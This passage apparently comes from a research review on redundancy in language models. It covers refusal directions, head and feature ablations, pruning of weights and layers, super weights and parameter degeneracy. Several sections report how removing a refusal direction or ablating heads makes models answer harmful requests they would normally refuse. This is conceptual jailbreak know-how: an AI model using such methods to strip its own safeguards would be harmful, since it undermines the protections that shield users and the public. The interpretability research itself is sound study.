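They then tested whether r was necessary and sufficient for refusal. When they removed the part of the stream along r, the models answered harmful requests they would normally refuse. When they added r, the models refused harmless requests.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues repeated the removal of the refusal direction in seven models. The rate of harmful answers, as scored by an automated judge, rose from 0.3–9 per cent to 53–80 per cent. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by less than 3 percentage points, although scores on a test of truthfulness fell by 3 to 8 points. The damage was therefore fairly specific to refusal. Removing the direction also disrupted refusal much more completely than ablating the three main name movers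 disrupted name completion in GPT-2 small.

### What removing a direction removes

A direction is not a component, so these two results are less comparable than they look. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the amount of it that lies along a direction is a sum too:

r̂ · z = r̂ · (starting vector) + Σ r̂ · (output of component i)

Here z is the stream, r̂ is r scaled to length 1, and the second term covers every head and MLP layer that has written to the stream so far.

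Suppose ten heads each add 1 to this total, and the model refuses whenever the total is above 4. Ablating any one head leaves 9, and ablating any five leaves 5, so the model still refuses. Removing the direction sets the total to zero no matter how many heads add to it.

Arditi and colleagues removed the direction throughout the network, which also prevents repair along it. If a backup head writes more to that direction in response, the intervention erases that contribution too. Other components could restore refusal only by using a different direction.

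Removing a direction reveals little about individual heads, as the name-completion task shows. Apart from normalisation, the logit of "Mary" is the dot product of the final stream and a fixed vector for "Mary". Removing that vector's direction from the final stream would set the logit to zero whether one head or eleven had copied the name, and even if the model had no backup heads.

The refusal experiments are good evidence that refusal depends on a shared representation, but they can't establish that it depends on a single component. They are also evidence against a second route that avoids the direction and is enough to produce refusal by itself. The neurons that carry most of a true-or-false verdict and the single weights that some models can't work without are components, so those cases are more direct evidence against redundancy.

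### Many components write to it

Measuring what each component adds to the refusal direction can show whether the direction has one main source. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, did this in OLMo-3-7B at the point where the model begins its reply. The strongest attention head accounted for 11.7 per cent of the heads' measured contribution, the top ten accounted for 45 per cent, and reaching 80 per cent took 67 heads. MLP layers supplied 38 per cent of everything written to the direction at that point.

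These figures measure direct contributions in the intact model, so they show that the contributions are spread across heads but not whether one head can replace another. Ablations give some evidence about that. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ranked heads by how much they write along the refusal direction and ablated the highest-ranked ones. Harmful answers became much more common once dozens of heads were ablated. Some heads ranked near the top on every prompt, and the researchers conclude that refusal is concentrated in a few heads. However, they are counting about 50 heads out of 1,024 as a few, while GPT-2 small has three main name movers.

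Their ranking also ignores the sign of what a head writes, so a head that opposes refusal can score as high as one that supports it. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identified heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models, and ablating 3 per cent of them brought the rate of harmful answers below 10 per cent. This test doesn't establish whether these heads oppose refusal less when the refusal signal is weaker.

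In Qwen-7B-Chat, one of the models that Huang and colleagues tested, heavy ablation had an effect that could be mistaken for self-repair. The share of replies that apologised and said the request was unclear rose from 4 per cent with 100 heads ablated to 46 per cent with 200. Huang and colleagues attribute this to growing incoherence rather than recovered refusal. An automatic search for apologetic phrases might not distinguish the two.

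Refusal survived the loss of more heads in models trained with randomly chosen heads switched off, a form of dropout. Training therefore partly determines how many heads support refusal. If the additional heads all write to the same direction, this redundancy would not protect a model from losing that direction.

Whole layers can be dispensable too. In *SafeDepth* (2026), changing one later layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six combinations of prompt and layer, while 170 other refusals remained refusals. Refusal can evidently survive changes to single layers but fail when researchers remove a direction that many layers share.

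The representation of refusal doesn't require attention heads. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) studied a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running memory instead of using attention. A single rotation mapped the refusal direction from a transformer into this model's internal space, where it still controlled refusal.

### Dormant features behind the direction

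In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence of backups. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent the residual stream as a set of rarely active features. They started with features whose output points roughly along the refusal direction, then searched for sets whose ablation made a model comply.

In Llama-3.1-8B, 77 of the 110 features in these sets were inactive on the prompts in question, as were 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma-2-2B. When Prakash and colleagues left these inactive features out of the ablation, the number of prompts on which it worked fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. Setting an inactive feature to zero should do nothing, so these features must have become active once the others were removed.

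This shows convincingly that the features were dormant, but it is less clear that they are backups for refusal. In Llama, 74 per cent of them became active after the ablation, almost always on the marker that opens the text. These models process text from left to right, so activity at the first position can't depend on the request that follows. The features were therefore responding to the ablation and not to anything harmful in the prompt. Many of them seem to be about punctuation or programming. Artificially activating the features made Gemma warn about, and then refuse, harmless requests, but in Llama it produced only garbled text with stray uses of "no".

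If at least some of these features do support refusal, they explain how a model can have backups and still stop refusing when one direction is removed. When features are ablated individually, others can still write along the same direction, but removing the direction eliminates what all of them write along it.

### More than one direction

Wollschläger and colleagues questioned whether the direction is unique. Instead of subtracting averages, they trained directions by gradient descent to have the properties that Arditi and colleagues had observed, with a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless requests. They then extended the search from single directions to cones. A cone contains every sum

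λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero and at least one above it

where the b's are perpendicular directions. With two of them, the cone is everything that lies between b₁ and b₂.

They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. To check the cones, they sampled 256 directions from each one and removed these directions one at a time. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

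A single true direction could explain at most part of the cone, because Wollschläger and colleagues also found a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the one computed from averages. In principle, a cone could form around a single direction. If five mutually perpendicular directions all lean equally towards it, each has a cosine of 0.45 with it, and removing any one of them removes a fifth of the signal. For a request near the threshold, that may be enough to stop the refusal.

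However, perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. Removing either of these two made the other weaker in later layers, as would happen if some component reads one and writes the other. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions a and b pass if, at every layer examined,

cos(z, a) is the same with or without b removed, and cos(z, b) is the same with or without a removed

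They found several directions that nearly met this standard and still affected refusal far more than random ones did, though each additional direction had a weaker effect. In Gemma-2-2B, removing more of these directions together eliminated more refusals. Removing several difference-of-averages directions from different layers did not, presumably because they are repeated measurements of much the same thing.

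Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. But these mechanisms are not simple backups for each other. If either of two directions were enough for refusal, the model would still refuse after losing one, as with the OR pair in the toy table. In fact, removing one direction often stops the refusal, so on those requests the model seems to need the directions' combined signal. Redundancy is more plausible for requests that the model still refuses after losing one direction but answers after losing several.

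Their search also has the same weakness as a search for circuits, because gradient descent may find a direction that controls the output but that the model rarely uses. To address this, they showed that some text inputs can weaken one of the independent directions, so direct intervention is not the only way to affect it. But they optimised those inputs to do this, so it is unclear how much the direction matters on ordinary requests. They also trained all the directions towards the same example answers, and acknowledge that this may have made fully distinct mechanisms harder to find.

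### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that have nothing to do with safety. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. These included refusals of requests involving crime or hate speech, but also of questions too incomplete to answer, tasks beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treated the model as a person.

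In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, though a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have cosines close to zero, so the kinds of refusal overlap considerably but are not the same.

Adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The models refused almost everything, including harmless requests, and the choice of direction mainly changed how they refused. A direction from questions that treat the model as human led to replies stressing that the model isn't human, while one from incomplete questions led to short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues describe the directions as one shared control knob.

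Part of this similarity comes from the design. The researchers chose the strength of each intervention so that the model would refuse at least 90 per cent of the harmful requests, which left little room for the directions to differ. Weaker interventions showed much the same trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals, and this is better evidence for a common control.

Removing a direction separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. After Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, the models still refused about 30 to 50 per cent of requests of the non-safety kinds. The table shows the share of refusals that disappeared on a pool of requests that the models normally refuse.

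| Direction removed | Qwen-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one kind of refusal (range over 11 kinds) | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0–14.1% |
| From a mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The low figures in the first row may not all reflect separate mechanisms. Removing one of the safety directions from Gemma-2-9B eliminated only 1.8 per cent of refusals, yet Wollschläger and colleagues raised the rate of harmful answers to 79 per cent in the same model, using a direction computed from far more examples. The two groups used different requests, which may explain part of the gap, but some of the single-kind directions are probably also poor estimates.

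The results in the second row again point to something close to a single direction. This can happen even when there are 11 different directions. If they have equal length and each pair has a cosine of 0.5, their average has a cosine of 0.74 with each of them, so removing the average removes much of what they share. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a small core of features that recur across the kinds of refusal and a longer list of features specific to one or a few. On this account, the 11 directions are different mixtures of partly shared features.

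Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) found greater overlap in a more closely controlled comparison, reported in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, matched within each set for topic and format. In each set, the model should refuse one prompt because it can't know the answer, refuse another because answering would be unsafe, and answer the other two. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosines between 0.70 and 0.79. These are the highest values at any layer, so the typical overlap is lower.

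The overlap was also asymmetric. A classifier trained to detect safety refusals from the residual stream detected knowledge refusals with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy, but one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63 per cent accurate on safety refusals. Son and colleagues suggest that earlier layers determine whether the model refuses, and later layers determine the grounds.

### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

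The difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests mixes harmfulness with refusal, because the model usually recognises harmful requests and refuses them. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by looking at harmful requests that models accepted and harmless ones that they refused. At the end of the user's instruction, residual stream activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, but by the end of the full prompt they clustered by whether the model was about to refuse.

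Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. To distinguish the two, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. The right answer was "No". Adding the harm direction tended to change the model's answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

A reader of their summary objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer, so the refusal direction had arguably not produced a real refusal. The authors replied that the direction may act quite superficially, by promoting words the model uses to refuse, which in this test meant "No". If so, it would favour "No" whether or not the model's judgement had changed. The test is therefore good evidence that the harm direction does more than trigger refusal phrases, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction does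 not affect the judgement of harm. Reblitz-Richardson later found that adding a harm direction reversed 33 per cent of such judgements in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, but a similar result in Llama-3.1-8B disappeared in a better-controlled test.

Other work also finds separate signals for harm and refusal. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and that the general pattern holds in five model families. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that in a multilingual model, the change accompanying refusal is almost perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with cosines no larger than 0.10. The harm signal is strongest in the middle of the network, while the refusal signal keeps growing towards the final layers.

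Refusal may then depend on a narrow signal between two broader stages. Many components could help recognise harm, and many later ones could turn the decision into words, but redundancy at either stage would not preserve refusal once the signal between them is gone. Reblitz-Richardson offers some support for this, finding that where the reply begins, the activity of four models varied along the equivalent of only 8 to 15 dimensions, far fewer than at positions within the request. In OLMo-3, refusal also seems to come largely from later training, since its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the nearest equivalent in the model before that training.

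The inputs to the refusal direction differ between models. Reblitz-Richardson used interchange interventions on pairs of similar requests, copying only the part of the internal activity that represents moral content. In OLMo-3, this reproduced 66 per cent of the full effect on the model's moral judgement but only 24 per cent of the effect on refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 79 and 85 per cent. The OLMo-3 result comes from 42 pairs, too few to establish the gap between judgement and refusal with confidence.

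The results of removing the refusal direction were consistent with this contrast. Removing it barely changed OLMo-3's accuracy on moral judgements but reduced Llama's from 75 to 60 per cent, while removing random directions hardly affected Llama. A single direction strongly influences refusal in both models, but the computations around it appear to differ.

The refusal direction therefore doesn't show whether a model detects harm with one general procedure or many narrow rules, because either could write to it. Zhao and colleagues report that harm directions vary across categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. This pattern would appear if separate detectors for each kind of harm all fed one refusal signal, but also if a single procedure detected harm and recorded its type. Researchers could test this by copying the harm signal from a request in one category into a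 request in another and checking whether later components respond the same way.

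## What pruning weights and layers shows

Developers prune trained networks mostly to make them cheaper to run. They can often remove half of a large model's weights, or a quarter of its layers, without lowering scores on some standard tests much. These results don't necessarily show that the removed parts were redundant, because a pruning method removes whatever it can while keeping a score high, whether or not another part of the network duplicates it.

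### Choosing which weights to remove

The simplest method, magnitude pruning, sets the smallest weights to zero. This can go wrong because the loss (the quantity that training minimises) may be very sensitive to a small weight. Second-order methods estimate this sensitivity from the curvature of the loss. Near a minimum, removing a weight w raises the loss by about

damage = ½ × h × w²

where h is the curvature for that weight. Removing a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 100 costs 0.5, while removing a weight of 1 with a curvature of 0.2 costs only 0.1. Magnitude pruning would remove the wrong one. LeCun, Denker and Solla introduced this estimate in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989) and used it to help shrink a network that read handwritten digits to a quarter of its size.

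The estimate treats each weight separately, so it misses redundancy. Suppose a network outputs w₁ + w₂, both weights are 1, and the loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². Removing either weight raises the loss by 1, but removing both raises it by 4, twice the sum of the separate estimates. Removing w₁ and raising w₂ to 2 leaves the loss unchanged. Later second-order methods adjust the surviving weights in this way.

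SparseGPT, which Frantar and Alistarh published in 2023, adjusts one weight matrix at a time. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, describe the general aim of such methods as keeping

‖(W − Ŵ)X‖²

as small as possible, where W is the original matrix, Ŵ is the pruned one and X holds inputs recorded on sample text. The pruned matrix only has to give similar outputs on typical inputs. SparseGPT removed 50 to 60 per cent of the weights of models with about 175 billion parameters in one pass, with little increase in perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token: a value of 10 means that it does as badly as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

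Wanda, an activation-aware method from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input, then removes the lowest-scoring weights without changing the rest. A weight of 0.1 with inputs around 50 scores 5, so it outranks a weight of 1 with inputs around 2. When Sun and colleagues removed half of Llama-7B's weights, perplexity rose from 5.7 to 7.3 with Wanda, 7.2 with SparseGPT and 17.3 with magnitude pruning.

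Wanda doesn't adjust the weights that survive pruning, so its result shows that they were already nearly sufficient. SparseGPT does adjust them, so a good result from it alone would show only that they could be made sufficient.

### Retraining, lottery tickets and heads

Retraining after pruning further weakens the evidence for redundancy, because the surviving weights may learn a function that they didn't have before. In the best-known example, which introduced the lottery ticket hypothesis, Frankle and Carbin (2018) trained small image classifiers, pruned them, reset the surviving weights to their values from before training, and trained again. Subnetworks with less than 10 to 20 per cent of the original weights matched the full networks' accuracy. A much smaller network can therefore learn the task from favourable initial weights, but this doesn't show that the large trained network held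 five or ten copies of the solution, especially since even untrained networks contain subnetworks that perform well.

The compute-intensive lottery-ticket procedure may not be necessary for language models. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) removed 30 to 50 per cent of the weights of pretrained transformers without retraining. Within that range, plain magnitude pruning did as well as lottery-ticket methods, but performance collapsed once pruning passed a sharp threshold.

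An attention head is a larger and more meaningful unit to remove than scattered weights. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel, Levy and Neubig removed up to 20 per cent of the heads in a translation model and 40 per cent of those in BERT, an early language model, without retraining either model or noticeably harming its performance. Some layers worked with a single head. This may be partly because backup heads took over, or because some of the removed heads never did much, and test scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

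### Deleting whole layers

The residual stream makes it possible to delete a layer, because the stream simply passes unchanged to the next one. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, reasoned that deletion should do little harm where the stream changes slowly. They measured the angular distance between the stream entering layer l and the stream entering layer l + n:

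d = (1/π) × arccos(cosine similarity of the two)

They then deleted the block of n layers with the smallest distance. In some runs they also "healed" the model by briefly fine-tuning it on ordinary web text.

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed almost flat as layers were removed, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The fall came after the loss of 45 to 55 per cent of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35 per cent in Mistral-7B, 25 per cent in Phi-2 and 20 per cent in the Qwen models. This method removed mostly deep layers, though the last layer was usually essential.

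Other measures worsened much earlier. After healing, the loss on web text rose slowly and steadily as Gromov and colleagues removed more layers, with no sudden jump at the point where MMLU scores collapsed. In Llama-2-70B, scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, and on a test of common-sense reasoning fell as soon as pruning began. Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers are important for storing knowledge, while deeper ones contribute more to reasoning.

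They also tried deleting the deepest layers, except the last, without measuring any distances. Accuracy quickly fell to near chance without healing, but with healing this method did about as well as the distance-based one. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning repairs the connection between the remaining layers rather than teaching the model new knowledge. Whether or not they are right, how essential a layer looks can depend on whether the model is retrained after the layer is removed.

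### What average scores hide

Models that write out long chains of reasoning are more fragile. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Qwen3-8B, which has 36. Its MMLU score declined gradually, but its score on 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, dropped to nearly zero once about a tenth of the layers were gone. The paper is inconsistent about where the collapse begins. Its overview puts it after the removal of one layer, but in the detailed tests the model still mostly worked with one layer removed and failed with two or three removed.

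Full fine-tuning on 10,000 worked solutions helped but did not restore the original performance, and the pruned model fell further behind the intact one when both had more tokens to reason with. A smaller model with one layer removed often got stuck in loops. On one AIME problem, it found the right prime number, 17, and then kept repeating the same statement about divisibility.

A simple explanation is that small errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time completes five steps without a mistake 99.5 per cent of the time, but a thousand steps only 37 per cent of the time. Damage this small would barely change its score on a multiple-choice test.

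Accumulated errors can't be the whole explanation. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, gave pruned models 200 short calculations such as (7 + 5) − 6 and scored only the first token of the answer. Removing single layers near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B substantially reduced accuracy, even though there was no chain of reasoning in which errors could accumulate. Removing layer 23 of a Qwen model greatly increased the number of unbalanced brackets in its code. Summarisation mostly stayed stable, so an average over many tasks could easily hide these specific losses.

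The researchers then removed a quarter of the layers from several models and fine-tuned the pruned models on answers that the intact versions had written. Llama kept about 90 per cent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63 per cent on tasks where it had to write out an answer. Even fine-tuning all the remaining weights on GSM8K's training problems raised Llama's score on new problems from 0.9 to only 51.5 per cent, compared with 79.3 per cent before pruning.

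A low score can also exaggerate the damage from pruning. Nguyen and colleagues pruned individual weights from reasoning models with SparseGPT and examined problems that the intact models had solved. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on a set of harder maths problems.

| Outcome | 50% of weights removed | 60% removed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 91.7% | 77.8% |
| Finished with a wrong answer | 4.5% | 5.4% |
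| Never finished | 3.8% | 16.8% |

Nearly all the additional failures were answers that never ended. With 60 per cent of the weights removed, 41 per cent of the unfinished attempts already contained the right answer, typically about an eighth of the way through. When Nguyen and colleagues fed this pruned model the intact model's reasoning, it still gave the marker that ends the reasoning a probability above 0.9 at the right place. With 70 per cent of the weights removed, that probability fell to about 0.04. Moderate pruning had therefore preserved much of the model's ability to solve the problems but damaged its ability to end its own reasoning.

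None of these benchmarks isolates facts that appear only a few times in the training data. A pruned model could lose many such facts with little change in its average score, so a flat MMLU curve is weak evidence that it has kept them.

### Whether deep layers do new work

Lad and colleagues (2024) deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in several language models, without fine-tuning, and the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original prediction accuracy, except when the changes involved the first or last layers. The fact that a deep layer can be removed does not by itself show that it duplicates earlier work. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that nearly all layers matter for predicting the current token, but that computations in the second half of the network depend very little on one another.

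The same work fitted linear maps between the layers of a shallow model and those of a deeper one. Layers at similar relative depths matched best, as they would if the deeper model spread the same kind of computation over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found similar underuse of depth in Qwen-2.5 models across several sizes, types of training and levels of task difficulty.

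Similarity between layers is weaker evidence of repetition than it appears. Suppose 50 layers each add a vector of length 1 to the stream, starting from zero, and every vector is perpendicular to the others. No layer repeats another, but the streams after layers 49 and 50 have a cosine similarity of √(49/50), or 0.99, because the first 49 vectors are in both. The angular distance that Gromov and colleagues used would be only 0.045.

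Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, make this point with a measure of how many distinguishable states the stream passes through. For L equally large and unrelated updates, it equals

2L / (L + 1)

which is less than 2 however many layers there are. Fifteen of the 16 models they tested scored even lower, largely because the layers' updates were correlated. Correlated updates may repeat the same work, but they may also refine a draft answer step by step, as the iterative inference hypothesis proposes.

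A model's tolerance of swapped layers doesn't show that the layers are duplicates either. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) distinguishes replacing one layer's weights with a copy of another's from exchanging the two layers' positions. An exchange keeps both layers' functions. For example, adding 3 to a number and then adding 5 gives the same result in either order, but adding 3 twice doesn't. In Garcia's tests, exchanging two layers never changed the output more than replacing one with the other.

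The choice of test also affects pruning. In Qwen3-8B, removing layer 7, the best candidate according to a measure of similarity between layers, raised perplexity by 9.6 per cent. Removing layer 17, the best candidate according to the exchange test, raised it by only 2.5 per cent. In Llama-3.1-8B, the replacement and exchange tests worked equally well for choosing which layers to remove.

A more direct test measures what layers compute only in combination. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, start with two layers, i and j. If h is the stream entering layer i, and gᵢ and gⱼ are what the layers add, their joint computation is

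δ = gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) − gⱼ(h)

This is zero if layer j adds the same thing whether or not layer i has run. For larger groups of neighbouring layers, Kim and Lim subtract everything that smaller groups can explain. They report the remainder's size relative to what the last layer in the group adds. During Pythia-6.9B's training, this relative size rose from 0.30 to 0.54 for pairs and from 0.02 to 1.40 for groups of six.

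Removing the joint part for groups of three multiplied that model's perplexity by 809, while removing a random direction of the same size multiplied it by 2. The difference was much smaller in another model, Amber-7B, where the factors were 1.8 and 1.05. A random direction is also a weak control, because later layers may hardly use it. Removing the joint part may do damage partly because it lies along directions the model uses for many purposes.

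These results still count against the idea that a trained network is just a stack of independent corrections. They are consistent with the weak dependence among deep layers, because the joint computation in Pythia-410M was concentrated in the early and middle layers. The deep layers seem to matter, especially for reasoning, but much of their work doesn't depend on long chains of other deep layers.

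### One weight that ruins a model

Not every weight can be removed safely. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that setting just one of Llama-7B's roughly 7 billion weights to zero ruined the model. They call it a super weight. For comparison, they also removed 7,000 other very large weights, some larger than the super weight.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
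|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 6.1 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Super weight removed, its main effect restored | 50.1% | 721 |

The super weight is in the output matrix of an early MLP layer, where it multiplies an input that is already unusually large. This produces a huge value in one entry of the residual stream, and the value keeps the same size and position through the later layers whatever the prompt. With the weight removed, restoring just that value recovered about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

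Without the super weight, the model strongly favours common words and punctuation. The intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81 per cent after "Summer is hot. Winter is", while the damaged model's most likely next word is "the", at 9 per cent.

Subramanian and colleagues confirmed the collapse in five models, using the super weight positions that Yu and colleagues had published. Removing two weights from OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13 to about 48,000. Removing the largest weights from five other models did nothing, so Subramanian and colleagues also conclude that super weights aren't universal. But those models may have super weights that they missed by selecting weights by size. Yu and colleagues had located super weights by looking for spikes in activity, and removing large weights was mostly harmless in Llama-7B too.

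Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, may be less vulnerable. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, a company blog post, Wesel (2025) reports that three such models could still write coherent text after losing their candidate super weights, but a fourth, from the Qwen3 family, could not. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes whole subnetworks that are similarly pivotal.

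A super weight shows that a model can have no effective backup for one part, even when thousands of other weights are dispensable. It doesn't show that the model's abilities are stored in that weight. A value that is the same for every prompt can't carry information about a particular prompt, so it more likely provides a constant that many other components rely on. Those components could belong to one algorithm or to hundreds of heuristics.

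The model can also learn to work without the original weight, but it needs further training to do so. The forum post *Superweight Surgery* reports that training a small patch to one row of a weight matrix in OLMo-1B recovered about 93 per cent of the lost performance. The patch did not simply recreate the missing weight.

### Four reasons why a part may be removable

A high pruning rate can reflect several quite different situations.

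| Reason | What the part does in the intact model | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Unused capacity | Nothing | Removing it does no harm, even in combination with other removals |
| Duplicated function | The same job as another part | Removing both does more harm than the separate removals added together |
| Rare corrections | Improves the output on a few inputs | The harm is concentrated on those inputs |
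| Wasteful encoding | Helps to store one function in more numbers than it needs | A shorter description gives the same outputs |

The last of these is the least obvious. A 1000 × 1000 matrix contains a million numbers. If it has rank 10, its thousand outputs depend on only ten combinations of the inputs, and it is the product of two thin matrices:

W = AB, where A is 1000 × 10 and B is 10 × 1000

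A and B together contain 20,000 numbers, 98 per cent fewer than W, yet their product AB computes exactly the same map. If every entry of W matters a little, setting any one of them to zero changes the map, so a method that deletes individual weights might be able to remove almost none of them.

Another 1000 × 1000 matrix might be zero except for 100 separate 10 × 10 blocks along its diagonal. Only 10,000 of its entries are in the blocks, so the other 99 per cent can be removed. This matrix computes 100 separate maps, each with its own inputs and outputs. The previous matrix allows almost the same saving but stores only a single map.

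### Counting the parameters that matter

Even 20,000 is slightly too many for the first matrix. For any invertible 10 × 10 matrix C,

AB = (AC)(C⁻¹B)

so 100 of the numbers are free to vary without changing the map, which leaves 19,900. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this kind of freedom degeneracy: many settings of the parameters implement the same function. They identify three internal sources of it.

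Parameters can be redundant because the activations in a layer are linearly dependent. If two neurons always have the same activation x, each neuron in the next layer receives w₁x + w₂x from them, and adding 1 to w₁ while subtracting 1 from w₂ doesn't change this sum. Since this works separately for every neuron in the next layer, one such dependence makes 1,000 parameters redundant if that layer has 1,000 neurons.

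The second case involves the gradients that pass back to a layer, which measure how the output responds to each neuron's input. If the output depends only on the sum of two neurons' inputs, the network can increase one and decrease the other by the same amount without changing the output. This freedom exists because later layers don't respond to some changes in the neurons, unlike in the first case, where earlier layers never produce certain variations.

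The third source is synchronised neurons. A ReLU neuron passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. If two neurons are always active for the same inputs, the layer either passes on both signals or zeroes both. Within limits, the weights before them can then mix their signals, and the weights after them can undo the mixing. Attention heads with identical attention patterns allow similar mixing.

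Bushnaq and colleagues don't expect this list to be complete, and they derive most of it for simpler networks than transformers. To count what is left after allowing for degeneracy, they define an effective parameter count:

N_eff(ε) = 2ε × (d/dε) log V(ε)

V(ε) is the volume of parameter settings whose outputs differ from the original network's by less than ε, on average over the training data. If k parameters matter, and changing each one raises the error in proportion to the square of the change, V grows as ε^(k/2), so the formula gives k.

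The count depends on the tolerance, ε. A parameter that only affects a few rare inputs hardly changes the average error, so it counts as free under a loose tolerance. A pruning benchmark has the same weakness because it also measures a parameter's effect as an average over chosen inputs.

All three sources of degeneracy can occur in a model that has only one algorithm for a task. Two neurons with the same activation might belong to duplicate circuits, or to a single circuit that is wider than it needs to be. Neither the fraction of removable weights nor the effective parameter count therefore measures how many algorithms the model has.

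An informative test would be to remove two separate groups of parts from a model, each alone and then both together, without any adjustment or retraining. If removing both did much more harm than the harm from removing each alone, added together, each group could at least partly make up for the loss of the other. Conditional co-ablation looks for this pattern among attention heads.

Researchers would then compare the model without A to the model without B to find out whether the two groups use the same method. They would check whether the two models make mistakes on different inputs. They would also use interchange interventions to copy an intermediate value, such as the sum in an arithmetic problem, from one model to the other before the final answer is in the residual stream. If the second model's answer changed in line with the copied value, both groups would probably support the same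 procedure.

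## Whether one algorithm can be redundant

The argument from redundancy to heuristics has four steps, each meant to follow from the one before:

1. The model still gives the right answer after losing some of its parts.
2. So several parts can each produce that answer.
3. So the model contains several procedures for the task.
4. So the model is an ensemble of heuristics.

Each inference can fail. Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1 unless the lost part was contributing. Ay and Krakauer (2006), who study biological networks, therefore measure robustness to a lost node in two ways: how much the node contributed, and how much the network's function changes without it. Even if the lost part did contribute, the other parts may be unable to do its job. If the right answer leads by 3 logits and the lost part supplied 1 of them, the answer still leads by 2 without it.

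Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, because each procedure might cover the whole task. For example, a model can find the largest of three numbers by comparing the first two and then comparing the larger with the third, or it can start with the last two. A model that did both would have two procedures, but neither would be a heuristic, because both always work.

An ensemble of heuristics doesn't have to be redundant either. A table that stores the answer to every two-digit addition separately is an extreme example, and deleting its entry for 36 + 59 loses that answer completely.

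The inference from step 2 to step 3 matters most for language models because it equates having several working parts with having several methods. Engineering has had a counterexample since the early days of computing.

### Three machines and a majority vote

Von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. His simplest scheme gives the same input to three identical machines and accepts the result that at least two of them produce. If each machine is wrong with probability η, and the errors are independent, then

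chance that the majority is wrong = 3η²(1 − η) + η³ = 3η² − 2η³

The first term is the probability that exactly two machines are wrong, and the second is the probability that all three are. If each machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time, these terms come to 2.7 and 0.1 per cent, so the majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) extends the formula to larger votes. With five machines, the error rate falls to 0.9 per cent.

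The formula does not depend on how the machines work. Three noisy copies of one procedure do as well as three different rules if their errors are independent. An ablation study would also produce the same numbers for both. If the question has a yes-or-no answer and an experimenter replaces one machine's output with coin flips, the majority's error rises to 10 per cent in both cases. Replacing a second machine's output raises it to 30 per cent.

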